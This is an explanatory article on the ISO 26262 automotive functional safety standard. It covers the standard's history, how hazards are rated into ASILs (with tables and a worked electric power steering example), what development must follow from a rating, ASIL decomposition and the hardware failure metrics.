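# ISO 26262: the functional safety standard for road vehicles, from its origins to the draft third edition

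## What is ISO 26262, and why did carmakers need their own version of IEC 61508?

ISO 26262 is the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles. It sets out what carmakers and their suppliers should do, from the first concept of a system to the scrapping of the car, so that a fault in the electronics or software does not hurt anyone. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the first edition in November 2011 and the second in 2018. ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508, an older standard that the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote for safety electronics in every industry.

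Functional safety means the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. In a basic guide to its standard, IEC (2004) gives the example of an electric motor that might overheat. A thermal sensor that cuts the power in time is functional safety, because the protection depends on a system responding correctly to its inputs. Heat-resistant insulation guards against the same hazard but is not functional safety. By the same reasoning, the term covers the electronics that fire a car's airbag but not its crumple zone.

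### Random and systematic failures

Electronic systems fail in two ways. A random hardware failure is the failure of a physical part at an unpredictable time. For example, nobody can predict which car's accelerator pedal will have a position sensor wear out, but a supplier who has made enough of these sensors can estimate the rate. A systematic failure has a definite cause in specification, design or manufacture, and only a change to the design or the process removes that cause. If the engine software contains an error that commands too much torque under some rare combination of inputs, every car with that software has the same error, and replacing the controller with another of the same type won't fix it. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2012), the guideline that forms Part 10 of the standard, classifies all software faults and some hardware faults as systematic.

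A second sensor is a good safeguard against one wearing out. The US National Academies' *Safety Assurance Processes for Automotive Electronics* describes electronic throttles in which two sensors read the pedal and a disagreement between them triggers a fault code. Duplicating a faulty program doesn't help, because both copies contain the same mistake. Testing finds some of these mistakes, but complex software has so many possible states that tests reach only a small share of them. This is why functional safety standards deal so much with how engineers work, as well as with the finished product.

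### IEC 61508 and its safety functions

IEC published the first edition of IEC 61508 in 1998 and the second in 2010. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) states the aim of helping each industry write its own version. The standard grew out of industrial process control and is modelled on a plant, where the "equipment under control" has hazards and engineers add safety functions to reduce the risk.

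IEC's guide gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which workers lift to clean the blade. A hazard analysis identifies the safety function. Once the cover is 5 mm open, a circuit must cut the motor and apply the brake so that the blade stops within one second. A risk assessment then determines how dependable this function must be, based on how badly the blade could injure someone and how often workers open the cover. In this example, the required level is SIL 2.

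SIL stands for Safety Integrity Level, a scale from 1 (lowest) to 4 (highest). For functions in continuous operation, each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* lists these ranges, and the right-hand column below converts them to the average time between dangerous failures.

| SIL | Dangerous failures per hour | One failure in |
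|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 to 10 million hours |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 to 100 million hours |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 100 million to 1 billion hours |

A hundred thousand hours is a little over eleven years of continuous running, so even SIL 1 is fairly demanding for a single device. But IEC 61508 acknowledges that engineers can calculate these figures only for hardware. For systematic failures, they have to judge which precautions are enough, and a higher SIL requires more rigorous techniques.

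All of this is part of a safety lifecycle, a fixed sequence of activities. It starts with concept and hazard analysis, continues through requirements, design, installation and validation, and ends with operation, modification and decommissioning.

### Why it fitted cars badly

Shortly before ISO 26262 appeared, David Ward of MIRA, a British automotive engineering consultancy, reviewed the difficulties of applying IEC 61508 to cars in *System safety in hybrid and electric vehicles* (2011). In his view, perhaps the most significant was the standard's reliance on a separate safety function. An engine controller produces torque when the driver asks for it, and the hazard is torque at the wrong moment. The same software that performs the function can cause the hazard, so there is no separate interlock to which an engineer could assign a SIL.

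ISO 26262 therefore starts from a safety goal, a top-level requirement for the whole vehicle. ISO's guideline uses the airbag as its example. One hazard is that the airbag deploys by itself, so the goal is to prevent it from deploying unless a crash requires it. A design might meet this goal by using two independent accelerometers and two firing circuits, and deploying the airbag only if both circuits close.

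IEC 61508 did fit cars in some respects. IEC's guide names anti-lock brakes and engine management among the systems that the standard covers, and it allows for a control system that carries out safety functions itself. Some carmakers did apply the standard directly. Ward even thought that the old model might suit parts of an electric car better than the new one, such as the interlock that shuts off the high-voltage circuit.

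A second difficulty was how to account for the driver. A dangerous malfunction in a car often causes no accident, because nobody was in the way or because the driver braked or steered out of trouble. IEC 61508 has no binding scheme for classifying hazards, so it has no binding way to take this into account. ISO 26262 does have such a scheme, and it includes how controllable the situation is. Engineers can rely on drivers only to a modest extent, however. Plant operators are trained on their safety systems but drivers get almost no training, so in Ward's view engineers have to plan for the reactions of an average person taken by surprise.

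Cars also differ in their scale of production. IEC 61508 is designed for one-off or low-volume systems, which engineers build, then install and validate on site. A carmaker must finish validation before volume production begins, so the lifecycle runs in a different order, and ISO 26262 adds production requirements that IEC 61508 lacks. Manufacturers have little contact with cars after selling them. Ward mentions that cars receive limited formal maintenance and that almost no systems exist for collecting data on incidents that electronics may have caused.

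Finally, carmakers share the work with suppliers, who design most of a car's subsystems and write most of its software. According to the National Academies, suppliers keep as much of the design confidential as they can, even from the carmaker. IEC 61508 has no specific requirements for work divided this way. Under ISO 26262, the customer and the supplier draw up a Development Interface Agreement, which sets out who does each safety activity and who hands over what.

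These structural problems turned out to be easier than deciding how safe is safe enough. Marcus Rau and Peter Weiß of the German testing company TÜV SÜD described the drafting, then still under way, in *Development of an Automotive Standard with focus on Functional Safety (ISO 26262)* (2008). They wrote that adapting IEC 61508 had looked fairly simple at first but became hard when the group tried to define acceptance criteria. Many systems already on the road did not meet the strict requirements of IEC 61508, yet their users accepted them. The existing requirements could not be applied at all to new driver assistance systems. It also seemed unreasonable to judge a comfort function by the same criteria as one that affects how the car moves.

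If hardly anyone was collecting data on electronic failures in service, as Ward says, then users' acceptance of existing systems shows only that drivers had not noticed a problem, not that the risk was low. That acceptance does explain why the drafters did not simply copy the old thresholds, since a good part of the existing fleet would have failed them.

### Why a SIL does not convert into an ASIL

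The new standard has its own scale, the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (lowest) to D (highest). Engineers assign a level by rating how severe the harm could be, how often the driving situation arises and how well people could control the outcome. Ward equates ASIL A, B and D "very approximately" with SIL 1, 2 and 3. ASIL C falls between SIL 2 and SIL 3, with specification and design requirements close to those of SIL 3 and testing requirements close to those of SIL 2. SIL 4 has no ASIL counterpart.

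Nothing more exact is possible, for two reasons. A SIL describes how reliably a safety function works, whereas an ASIL belongs to a safety goal and describes how strictly engineers must guard against violating it. A SIL is also defined as a probability, unlike an ASIL. ISO's guideline gives this second difference as the main reason for the new name, though it adds that the ASIL requirements do come with probabilistic targets.

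The separate automotive scale creates difficulties for companies that sell to several industries. IEC 61508 and the standards derived from it are supposed to share the same safety integrity levels, so that a motor controller built to SIL 3 for one sector can be used in another. An ASIL D rating does not carry over in this way, and Ward expected this to become a major challenge for electric-car components, many of which are closely related to those in industrial machinery.

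### From a German working group to an ISO standard

A British consortium, MISRA, published an automotive interpretation of the emerging IEC rules as early as 1994, but the push that led to ISO 26262 came from Germany. Hans-Leo Ross, who took part as an engineer at the supplier Continental Teves, gives the fullest account in *Functional Safety for Road Vehicles* (2016). He writes that the German industry took notice when IEC 61508 became a German standard in 2001. Correspondence between the carmakers' association VDA and the association of technical inspection bodies led to an expert group, AK16, within the automotive standards committee FAKRA. By 2004 the group had sketched the first structures of the later standard and was working out details with French colleagues.

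The international working group, ISO/TC22/SC3/WG16, first met in Berlin from 31 October to 2 November 2005. (The foreword to Ross (2016) gives the year as 2015, a misprint; the book's *Introduction* dates the first international groups to 2005.) France and Germany sent the largest delegations, and Japan, the United States, Sweden and Britain also took part. People still called the document the "FAKRA-Norm". Japanese engineers had their own working group from 2005, according to the Japan Automobile Research Institute (JARI) page *Functional Safety (ISO26262)*.

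Working drafts were circulating by 2008, and a public draft followed in July 2009. Companies began using the draft before the text was final, and Ward wrote in 2011 that it was already regarded as the state of the art in Europe, North America and Japan. Everybody had wanted a lean standard, Ross recalls, but it ended up with ten parts and about a thousand requirements.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011) carries the date 15 November 2011. That applies to Parts 1 to 9. Part 10 did follow in 2012, on 1 August, and it contains guidance only; wherever it conflicts with another part, the other part prevails. The first edition runs as follows:

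- Part 1: vocabulary
- Part 2: management of functional safety
- Part 3: concept phase, including the hazard analysis
- Parts 4, 5 and 6: development of the system, the hardware and the software
- Part 7: production and operation
- Part 8: supporting processes, such as the agreements with suppliers
- Part 9: analyses related to the ASIL and to safety
- Part 10: guideline

The core parts follow the V-model, a development sequence that descends from requirements to detailed design and climbs back through matching levels of testing.

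The first edition covered only series-production passenger cars of up to 3,500 kg. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* of 2018 extended the scope to all series-production road vehicles except mopeds. The first edition left out electric shock, fire and similar hazards unless a malfunction directly causes them. It also left out nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its job when nothing is broken. Systems already on sale or in development on the publication date were exempt, and if a company later changed one, only the changes had to follow the standard. A carmaker could therefore launch a car in 2013 with a brake controller that had not been developed to ISO 26262 without breaking the standard's rules.

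### The National Academies' view in the wake of the Toyota affair

While the final draft was being voted on, a committee of the US National Academies was studying vehicle electronics for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. The study followed many complaints that Toyota cars had accelerated without the driver's intention, and suspicion that the electronic throttle was to blame. The committee visited four large carmakers and a major supplier. It found that they all used broadly similar safety processes, but that each had developed its own and regarded it as proprietary.

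The National Academies described ISO 26262 as a voluntary standard that the industry had started because electronics were making cars and their development more complex. Its developers hoped it would lead to more transparent and more consistently rigorous practices. Many companies said they would follow it. Joseph Miller of the supplier TRW, a member of the drafting group, told the Academies' committee that the transition would be hard even for firms that already did most of the work, because of the new documents and the effects on their organisation.

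The committee wrote that the standard might give regulators and the public more confidence. The question that mattered most to NHTSA was whether the standard's influence on practice and safety would justify that confidence, which the committee said "cannot be assessed at this time". This was fair, since the standard was not yet in force. The committee also warned that even the strictest adherence to a process standard cannot guarantee safe software, in part because a component that engineers rated as non-critical, and tested less, may cause a critical one to fail.

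### What legal force it has

No law made ISO 26262 compulsory when it appeared. Automotive IQ's *Car safety*, a trade article, calls it rare among safety standards because no government had demanded it, and says manufacturers still adopted it quickly. They did so partly because of vehicle approval and partly because of liability.

In the United States, approval rules put little pressure on carmakers to follow ISO 26262. Federal standards specify which safety features a car must have and how well they must perform, and manufacturers certify their own compliance. According to the National Academies, NHTSA does not prescribe or certify design methods, safety analyses or test protocols. The European Union requires manufacturers to obtain a type-approval certificate before they can sell a model. They have to show, usually to independent auditors, that they carried out certain tests and development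 steps, including safety analyses. A company that follows ISO 26262 will already have much of this kind of evidence. The framework directive that the National Academies committee cited dates from 2007, four years before ISO 26262, and the EU has since replaced it.

Liability law probably matters more. The German lawyer Ekkehard Helmig set out the argument in a conference paper for IQPC. German statute requires only that a product be safe. The Federal Court of Justice has added that a manufacturer must take every safety measure that is necessary and reasonable by the state of the art in science and engineering at the time of sale, and cannot excuse itself by pointing to what is customary in the trade. Since the car industry treats ISO 26262 as the state of the art, it becomes a benchmark in court even though it is a private standard, and a carmaker that ignored it would have to explain why.

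Helmig infers this from general case law, not from a judgment on ISO 26262, and courts in other countries may reason differently. In Helmig's reading, a company that has followed every clause of the standard may still be liable if the state of the art required more, and it must still warn drivers of the remaining risks. Suppliers can also be liable under contract, because the Development Interface Agreement makes their share of the safety work an obligation that the customer can enforce.

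## How does the standard rate the danger of a malfunction?

Development under ISO 26262 starts with a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). Engineers work out how a system could endanger people if it malfunctioned. They then give each danger an ASIL or a rating of QM (quality management), for which ISO 26262 adds no safety requirements. They can do this before anyone has designed the system in detail.

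### From the item to the safety goals

Part 3 of ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) starts with the item definition, which states what the item includes and what it does. The item is the system, or combination of systems, that performs a vehicle function. Engineers then list the hazards by asking how each function could go wrong and what the malfunction would do to the vehicle. The same hazard can be harmless in a car park and deadly on a motorway, so engineers combine each hazard with different driving situations, and each combination is called a hazardous event.

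Engineers classify every hazardous event by severity, exposure and controllability, then use a table to convert the three classes into an ASIL or QM. They then write a safety goal for each event that receives an ASIL, as *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) describes. They may merge similar goals, but the merged goal keeps the highest ASIL.

Engineers assume that the malfunction happens, however unlikely it is, and rate the danger that follows. They also rate the item as if it had no internal safety mechanisms, a rule that Schranner, Abassi Misheni and Warnecke (2020) set out in *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development*. Suppose that a steering controller will contain a monitor that cuts the motor as soon as the torque looks wrong. If the rating took the monitor into account, it would be low, because unwanted steering would last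 only a fraction of a second and any driver could cope with it. The engineers could then develop the monitor with little rigour, and would no longer have grounds for assuming that it works.

### Severity, exposure and controllability

Severity is the extent of the harm to anyone involved, including people outside the car. One accepted method uses the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which grades injuries from 1 to 6. With this method, an event is S3 if the probability of a grade 5 or 6 injury is above 10%. The speeds in the severity examples below come from rules that Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment* for a small driverless pod, not from the standard.

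Exposure concerns the driving situation, not the fault. Engineers can rate it by how often the situation arises or by its share of driving time. The consultancy Kugler Maag considers frequency suitable for faults that matter only in certain situations, such as an airbag that fails to fire in a collision. The German carmakers' association VDA publishes a catalogue of situations with their exposure classes, and Schranner and colleagues take the E3 and E4 examples from it.

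Controllability is the ability of the driver or others at risk to avoid the harm by reacting in time. Engineers have to allow for foreseeable misuse, such as following the car in front too closely.

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | No injuries | Pod hits a fixed structure below 11 km/h |
| S1 | Light and moderate injuries | The same at 11 to 16 km/h |
| S2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | The same above 16 km/h |
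| S3 | Survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Pod hits an oncoming pedestrian above 16 km/h |
| E0 | Incredible | An aircraft lands on the road ahead |
| E1 | Less than once a year for most drivers | Jump-starting the car |
| E2 | A few times a year for most drivers | Driving with a loaded roof rack |
| E3 | Once a month or more for an average driver | Driving on a road with low grip |
| E4 | Almost every drive | Driving straight ahead with normal grip |
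| C0 | Controllable in general | The radio suddenly gets louder |
| C1 | At least 99% of people can usually avoid harm | The steering is still locked as the driver sets off |
| C2 | At least 90% can usually avoid harm | Steering responds too weakly on a country road |
| C3 | Fewer than 90% can usually avoid harm | The car steers by itself at 110 km/h in heavy traffic |

If any of the three classes is zero, the event gets no ASIL. The table for all other combinations is as follows.

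| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) includes a shortcut for finding the ASIL by adding the three class numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. This works because a step in any of the three ratings counts the same. Half of the 36 combinations give QM, and only one gives D.

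### A worked example: electric power steering

The Volpe Center, a research centre of the US Department of Transportation, carried out and published a full HARA for NHTSA. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Electric Power Steering System* (Becker, Nasser and colleagues, 2018) follows the first edition of the standard. It covers a system that adds motor torque to the driver's effort at the steering wheel. The system can also steer independently of the driver, for instance to correct for a crosswind, and it turns the rear wheels.

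The team listed 27 functions of this item and applied seven guidewords to each one, including "loss of function", "more than intended" and "incorrect direction". Engineers call this technique a hazard and operability study. The team found 150 malfunctions, 91 of which could lead to a hazard. For example, if the torque sensor reads the driver's effort in the wrong direction, the motor may steer the car the wrong way. The team also ran a second analysis, which looks for unsafe commands from the controller, and consulted a published list of steering hazards. After removing overlaps, it had four hazards.

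| Hazard | ASIL | Safety goal for the steering system |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended sideways movement or rotation of the car | D | Prevent unintended self-steering in any direction |
| Too little sideways movement or rotation | C | Provide the correct level of steering assistance |
| Sudden loss of steering assistance without warning | B | Prevent unintended loss of assistance |
| Sluggish response because the rear wheels drag | A | Prevent rear-wheel drag |

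To rate these hazards, the team defined 26 driving situations from seven variables, including speed, traffic, visibility and road type. One hazardous event was unintended sideways movement at 100 to 130 km/h in heavy traffic, with good visibility and a good road surface.

- **Severity: S3.** The car could hit another vehicle or roll over, with something intruding into the passenger compartment. The team put the probability of an injury of grade 5 or 6 above 10%.
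- **Exposure: E4.** Such driving makes up more than 10% of average driving time.
- **Controllability: C3.** The situation is very difficult to control, especially if the driver loses steering completely.

The sum is 10, so the event is ASIL D, and so is the goal of preventing self-steering.

If the team had judged that 90% of drivers could avoid harm, controllability would have been C2, the sum 9 and the event ASIL C. Becker and colleagues did assume that the driver has more control for some cases of this hazard, when the system steers too much but still in the direction the driver chose. They moved these cases to the second safety goal, with ASIL C. The first goal stayed at ASIL D because a goal takes the highest ASIL of any hazardous event it covers.

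### How far the result depends on the raters

The table is exact, but the ratings that go into it are largely judgements. Exposure, for example, depends heavily on how finely engineers divide driving into situations. Becker and colleagues did not separate bends from straight roads when rating unintended sideways movement, and they note that doing so would probably have lowered the exposure. If a situation takes up 12% of driving time, it is rated E4. If engineers split it into bends and straights at 6% each, both fall to E3, and an ASIL D becomes an ASIL C with no change to the car.

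The standard tells engineers not to choose a level of detail that lowers the ASIL inappropriately, but they still have to decide what is inappropriate. A finer division can be legitimate. *A Scenario-Based Approach to Assess Exposure for ASIL Determination* (2014) argues that the standard's example tables may set exposure too high. But as Khastgir and colleagues point out, a higher ASIL makes development more expensive, so the industry always has a reason to prefer a lower one.

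For controllability, the standard gives percentages of drivers but, according to Khastgir and colleagues, no clear criteria for deciding which class a situation belongs to. In practice, experienced test drivers make the judgement with the help of statistics. Calculation can support them. Schranner and colleagues consider a car turning on a slippery city street when a fault commands full engine torque. They compute

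P = (F∥² + F⊥²) / Fμ²

for each axle, where F∥ is the accelerating force, F⊥ the cornering force and Fμ the most force that the tyres can transmit. Above 1, the tyres lose grip and the car leaves its path. This allows engineers to find the most dangerous of many variants of a model, and rate only that one. But the formula only ranks the variants. Someone still has to decide whether the worst of them is C2 or C3.

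Khastgir and colleagues tested how much experts disagree. Their twelve participants had experience of automotive safety assessment, and eight had taken part in international committee discussions on ISO 26262. In three groups of four, the participants rated two hazardous events for a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h. In one event the pod drove into a pedestrian or cyclist, and in the other it braked without reason. The participants worked in four 25-minute rounds. The researchers reshuffled the groups after the first and third rounds, and handed out rules for rating severity and controllability before the third.

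In the first round, each of the three groups gave the collision a different ASIL, from A to C. In the second, two groups chose C and one chose QM, three levels lower. All three had rated the severity as S3, so the difference came entirely from exposure and controllability. The rules did not help at first, and in the third round the groups again gave three different ratings for each event. In the fourth, they all rated the braking event as ASIL A but still disagreed about the collision. The researchers had written no rules for exposure because they expected everyone to choose E4, but for the collision, exposure varied more than severity or controllability.

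The experiment shows that people who know the standard well can rate the same event anywhere from QM to ASIL C. But it was small and concerned an unusual vehicle, which some participants said they needed more information about, so we can't use it to estimate how often experienced teams disagree about ordinary brakes or steering.

More recent evidence looks better, although it doesn't measure how far two separate companies would agree. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, collected 3,000 cases from industrial HARAs, all about unintended drive force. Two safety engineers independently reviewed each case and agreed about 90% of the time, and a senior engineer settled the rest. The two had first gone through the definitions and difficult cases in a calibration phase, and they were reviewing existing entries, including written descriptions, instead of rating events from scratch. The figure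 suggests that shared training helps.

Wu and colleagues used the cases to test nine AI language models, among them GPT-5.5. The best score for the ASIL was 0.261, on a measure that gives every class equal weight and reaches 1 if all answers are right. Of the three ratings, the models did worst on controllability, where the best score was 0.216. In one case, a car slowing down at 40 km/h suddenly produced drive force while a pedestrian or cyclist was crossing 33 m ahead. The engineers chose C1, because the driver had room to react, and arrived at ASIL B. A model chose C3, which led to ASIL D. Rating a hazard too low is more dangerous than rating it too high. When asked to write out their reasoning first, the models wrongly rated 41.0% of ASIL A to C cases as QM, up from 14.9%. Some of the disagreement with the engineers may reflect house conventions, which each model had only three worked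 examples to learn from.

ISO 26262 provides some protection against inconsistent ratings. Engineers must choose the higher class whenever there is reasonable doubt, and Part 3 requires them to verify the finished HARA. A reviewer can catch a missing situation or an implausible class, but a reviewer who shares the original team's assumptions will probably accept its ratings. Having a second team repeat the analysis independently would be a stricter check, but Khastgir and colleagues consider it impractical given the industry's deadlines and costs.

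Published guides cover some parts of the rating better than others. SAE International, an engineering association, offers a rating method and worked examples in its document J2980. Khastgir and colleagues found that the 2015 version had one table relating severity to the speed and type of collision, but no guidance on exposure or controllability. The VDA catalogue provides some of the missing guidance on exposure. Such guides can make companies' ratings more consistent, but if a catalogue puts a situation in the wrong class, everyone who uses it will make the same mistake.

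### When nobody is driving

Controllability assumes that somebody can react. Becker, Brewer and colleagues, in *Functional Safety Considerations for Foundational Steering Systems*, describe how this changes with the level of automation. At Level 2, the car steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. People struggle to stay attentive when they only have to watch, so the paper distinguishes between engaged and disengaged drivers. At Level 3, the driver takes over after a transition period, during which the car must keep driving. At Levels 4 and 5, the car must be able to reach a state of minimum risk even if nobody responds.

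If no one can take over, the cautious choice is C3, although a pedestrian may still be able to jump aside. The ASIL then depends only on severity and exposure. In the Volpe example, the controllability rating for too little steering would rise from C2 to C3, which would raise the ASIL from C to D. The ASIL for loss of steering assistance could rise even more, because it was set at B on the assumption that the driver could still turn the wheels by hand.

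Khastgir and colleagues' rules for their pod, which had no steering wheel or pedals, instead derived controllability from the pod's speed, how hard it could brake, the distance to the obstacle and the time left before a collision. This makes controllability a property of the vehicle rather than of the people in and around it. If the emergency braking is part of the item under analysis, the rules also come close to giving credit for a safety mechanism, which the HARA is supposed to exclude.

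Johansson and Sanfridson argue that the HARA of the 2018 edition does not directly suit automated driving, because the number of relevant situations may be vast and the system's own decisions affect exposure. For example, a car that avoids motorways in fog is rarely exposed to that situation. They propose defining classes of consequences and setting a maximum frequency for each, which would bring back numerical limits like those that define a SIL.

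The difficulty is smaller for a vehicle with a narrow task. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) presents a detailed HARA under ISO 26262 for a vehicle that protects roadworks on the hard shoulder of a motorway without human supervision. It meets far fewer situations than a driverless taxi in a city.

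## What must engineers do once the rating is set?

In its analysis of electric power steering, the Volpe team set the goal of preventing unintended self-steering and rated it ASIL D. Engineers must then turn this goal into requirements for sensors, circuits and software, build the system, and show at each level that it meets those requirements. The table lists the steps and the part of the 2018 edition that governs each.

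| Step | Part | For the steering goal |
|---|---|---|
| Functional safety concept | 3 | Decide what the system must do about a fault |
| Technical safety concept and system design | 4 | Decide how, with which components and how fast |
| Hardware development | 5 | Design the circuits and estimate how often they fail |
| Software development | 6 | Design, write and test the program |
| Integration and testing | 4 | Combine hardware and software, then the whole system, then the car |
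| Safety validation | 4 | Check in the car that the steering meets the goal |
| Release for production | 2 | Decide whether the evidence justifies starting production |
| Production, operation, service and decommissioning | 7 | Control manufacture, repair and scrapping |

### Down the V: from goal to design

In the functional safety concept, engineers derive requirements from the safety goal and assign them to elements of the item. They have to choose a safe state, an operating mode without unreasonable risk. Becker and colleagues give three examples for electric power steering: switching off assistance at high speed only, returning the rear wheels to straight ahead and leaving them there, or switching off all assistance. In each case the system also warns the driver.

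A safe state for one safety goal can violate another. Switching off the steering motor stops the car from steering itself, but doing so suddenly and without warning violates the goal of preventing unintended loss of steering assistance.

Electric power steering can be fail-safe. In one design, two controllers compare their results, and if the results differ, the system shuts down and the driver steers by muscle power. Steer-by-wire without a steering column has no such fallback, so it must be fail-operational, meaning it keeps working after a first fault. One solution is to have three controllers vote and to cut off any that the other two outvote. Becker and colleagues point out that a car whose driver may not be ready to take over also needs either fail-operational steering or a second system that can steer, for instance by braking individual wheels.

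The technical safety concept adds the engineering detail. Suppose the functional requirement is to cut the motor when its torque does not match the driver's effort. The technical requirements would specify how large the mismatch may be, how long it may last and which chip cuts the current. The time limit comes from the fault tolerant time interval, roughly how long a fault can persist before it may cause a hazardous event. Under Part 5 of the standard, engineers cannot count the benefit of a safety mechanism in the hardware calculations if it reacts too slowly.

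Engineers then divide the requirements between hardware and software. Each requirement inherits the ASIL of its safety goal, and a hardware element that serves several requirements takes the highest ASIL among them.

### Up the V: from testing to the scrapyard

Testing follows the same levels in reverse, and safety validation comes last. The earlier tests check the system against its specification, whereas validation checks the finished car against the safety goals. Engineers must also validate the assumptions behind the ASIL, including those about how drivers react. If a team chose C2 because it expected most drivers to hold the wheel against the motor, it must now provide evidence for that.

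Planning for production starts during system development. Engineers identify safety-related special characteristics, which are properties the factory must control, such as the calibration of a torque sensor. They also write instructions for repair and decommissioning. Part 8 covers supporting work throughout, including change management and confidence in software tools. A faulty compiler, for example, could introduce an error into a correct program.

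### How the ASIL sets the rigour

Most requirements apply to all four ASILs, but the recommended methods vary by ASIL. The standard lists these methods in tables, where "++" means highly recommended, "+" means recommended, and "o" means no recommendation for or against. The first edition's table for analysing a hardware design is a short example.

| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive analysis, such as a fault tree | o | + | ++ | ++ |
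| Inductive analysis, such as failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |

In a fault tree, engineers start from the unwanted event, here the car steering itself, and work down to possible causes. In an FMEA, they start from each part, ask how it could fail and work up to the effects. At ASIL D, they would normally do both.

Engineers may use a method that isn't listed in the tables if they can justify it. ISO's Part 2 is similarly flexible about requirements. A company that claims compliance must meet each one, show that it does not apply, or explain why the deviation is acceptable. Two compliant companies may therefore have done rather different work, and whether their reasons are accepted depends a lot on who judges them.

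The confirmation measures include confirmation reviews of important documents, a functional safety audit of whether the company followed its processes, and a functional safety assessment of whether the item achieves functional safety. The higher the ASIL, the more independent the people carrying out these measures must be. The assessor must come from another team for ASIL C, and from another department or organisation, with separate management and resources, for ASIL D.

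The company also compiles a safety case, an argument that the item is functionally safe, supported by documents from all the earlier steps. Managers consider the results of the confirmation measures before releasing the item for production.

### Splitting an ASIL between two elements

Developing everything to ASIL D is expensive. Part 9 allows ASIL decomposition, in which engineers split a requirement between two sufficiently independent elements that can each meet it alone. An ASIL D requirement can become two requirements rated B(D), or one C(D) and one A(D), or one D(D) and one QM(D). The letter in brackets records the original rating, which still determines the hardware targets.

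In the steering example, one controller might calculate the motor torque while a second chip checks the result and can cut the current. If each can prevent self-steering on its own, engineers may develop both to B(D), because the car steers itself only if both fail.

A shared cause of failure removes this protection. Both chips might draw power from the same regulator, read the same faulty sensor or overheat together. Suppose each chip has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during some period. If the failures are independent, the chance of both failing is 1 in a million. If 1% of each chip's failures come from a cause that disables both, that chance rises about tenfold, to about 1 in 100,000.

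Engineers have to analyse dependent failures before they rely on decomposition, and ISO added guidance on this analysis in 2018. Duplicating software does not by itself make the copies independent, and even separately written programs may share an error if both teams worked from the same incorrect specification.

### The hardware numbers

Part 5 adds calculations for random hardware failures. Engineers go through the ways each hardware part can fail and classify the faults by their effect on the safety goal.

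- **Single-point fault:** it violates the goal directly, and no safety mechanism covers the part.
- **Residual fault:** a mechanism covers the part but does not catch this fault, which violates the goal directly.
- **Latent fault:** it does no harm alone, but neither a mechanism nor the driver notices it, and a second fault may then violate the goal. A dead monitoring chip is an example.

Other faults are safe, or the system or driver notices them in time. Let λ be the total failure rate of the safety-related hardware, λₛ the rate of single-point and residual faults, and λₗ the rate of latent faults. Two metrics then measure how well the design copes with faults:

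Single-point fault metric = 1 − λₛ / λ

Latent-fault metric = 1 − λₗ / (λ − λₛ)

A third measure, the probabilistic metric for random hardware failures (PMHF), estimates how often such failures violate the goal per hour of operation. The standard's target values are as follows.

| Measure | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault metric, at least | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| Latent-fault metric, at least | 60% | 80% | 90% |
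| PMHF per hour, below | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ |

The values for ASIL B are recommendations, and ASIL A has no targets. Engineers can replace the PMHF with a second method, which evaluates each possible cause of a violation separately.

In an invented example, a steering controller's parts have a total of 1,000 failures per billion hours. The circuits that drive the motor account for 200 of these, and a monitor detects 97% of them, which leaves 6 residual failures. An unmonitored part adds 2 single-point failures, so λₛ is 8. Another 60 failures are latent.

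- Single-point fault metric: 1 − 8/1,000 = 99.2%
- Latent-fault metric: 1 − 60/992 = 94.0%

Both meet the targets for ASIL D. The PMHF includes the 8 direct violations per billion hours and a small contribution from latent faults. Over a car's life of 10,000 hours, the chance that a latent fault is present is at most about 60 × 10,000 / 1 billion, or 0.0006. Even if any further failure would then violate the goal, this adds only 992 × 0.0006, or about 0.6 per billion hours. The total of 8.6 × 10⁻⁹ per hour is just under the limit. A million such cars, each running for 400 hours a year, would have three or four violations a year.

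The design passes only narrowly. If the monitor detected 95% of failures instead of 97%, there would be 10 residual failures and λₛ would be 12. The single-point fault metric would fall to 98.8% and the PMHF would exceed 10⁻⁸, so the design would miss both targets. Making every part twice as reliable would roughly halve the PMHF but leave the two percentages unchanged, because they measure how well the safety mechanisms work.

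*Development of ECU Hardware for EPS Conforming to Functional Safety (ISO26262)* (Ito, 2016) describes how the Japanese steering supplier JTEKT adopted these calculations. The company had previously carried out FMEA without numbers. To comply, it added each component's failure rate and the share of failures that the safety mechanisms detect. The failure rates depend on the component's type and size and the surrounding temperature, so the result is a design estimate, not a measurement of cars in use.

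### Why software gets no failure rate

Part 6 has no equivalent calculation for software. Software errors are systematic, and an error causes trouble only when its triggering conditions occur. Engineers could estimate how often those conditions occur only for an error they had already found, and then they would correct it.

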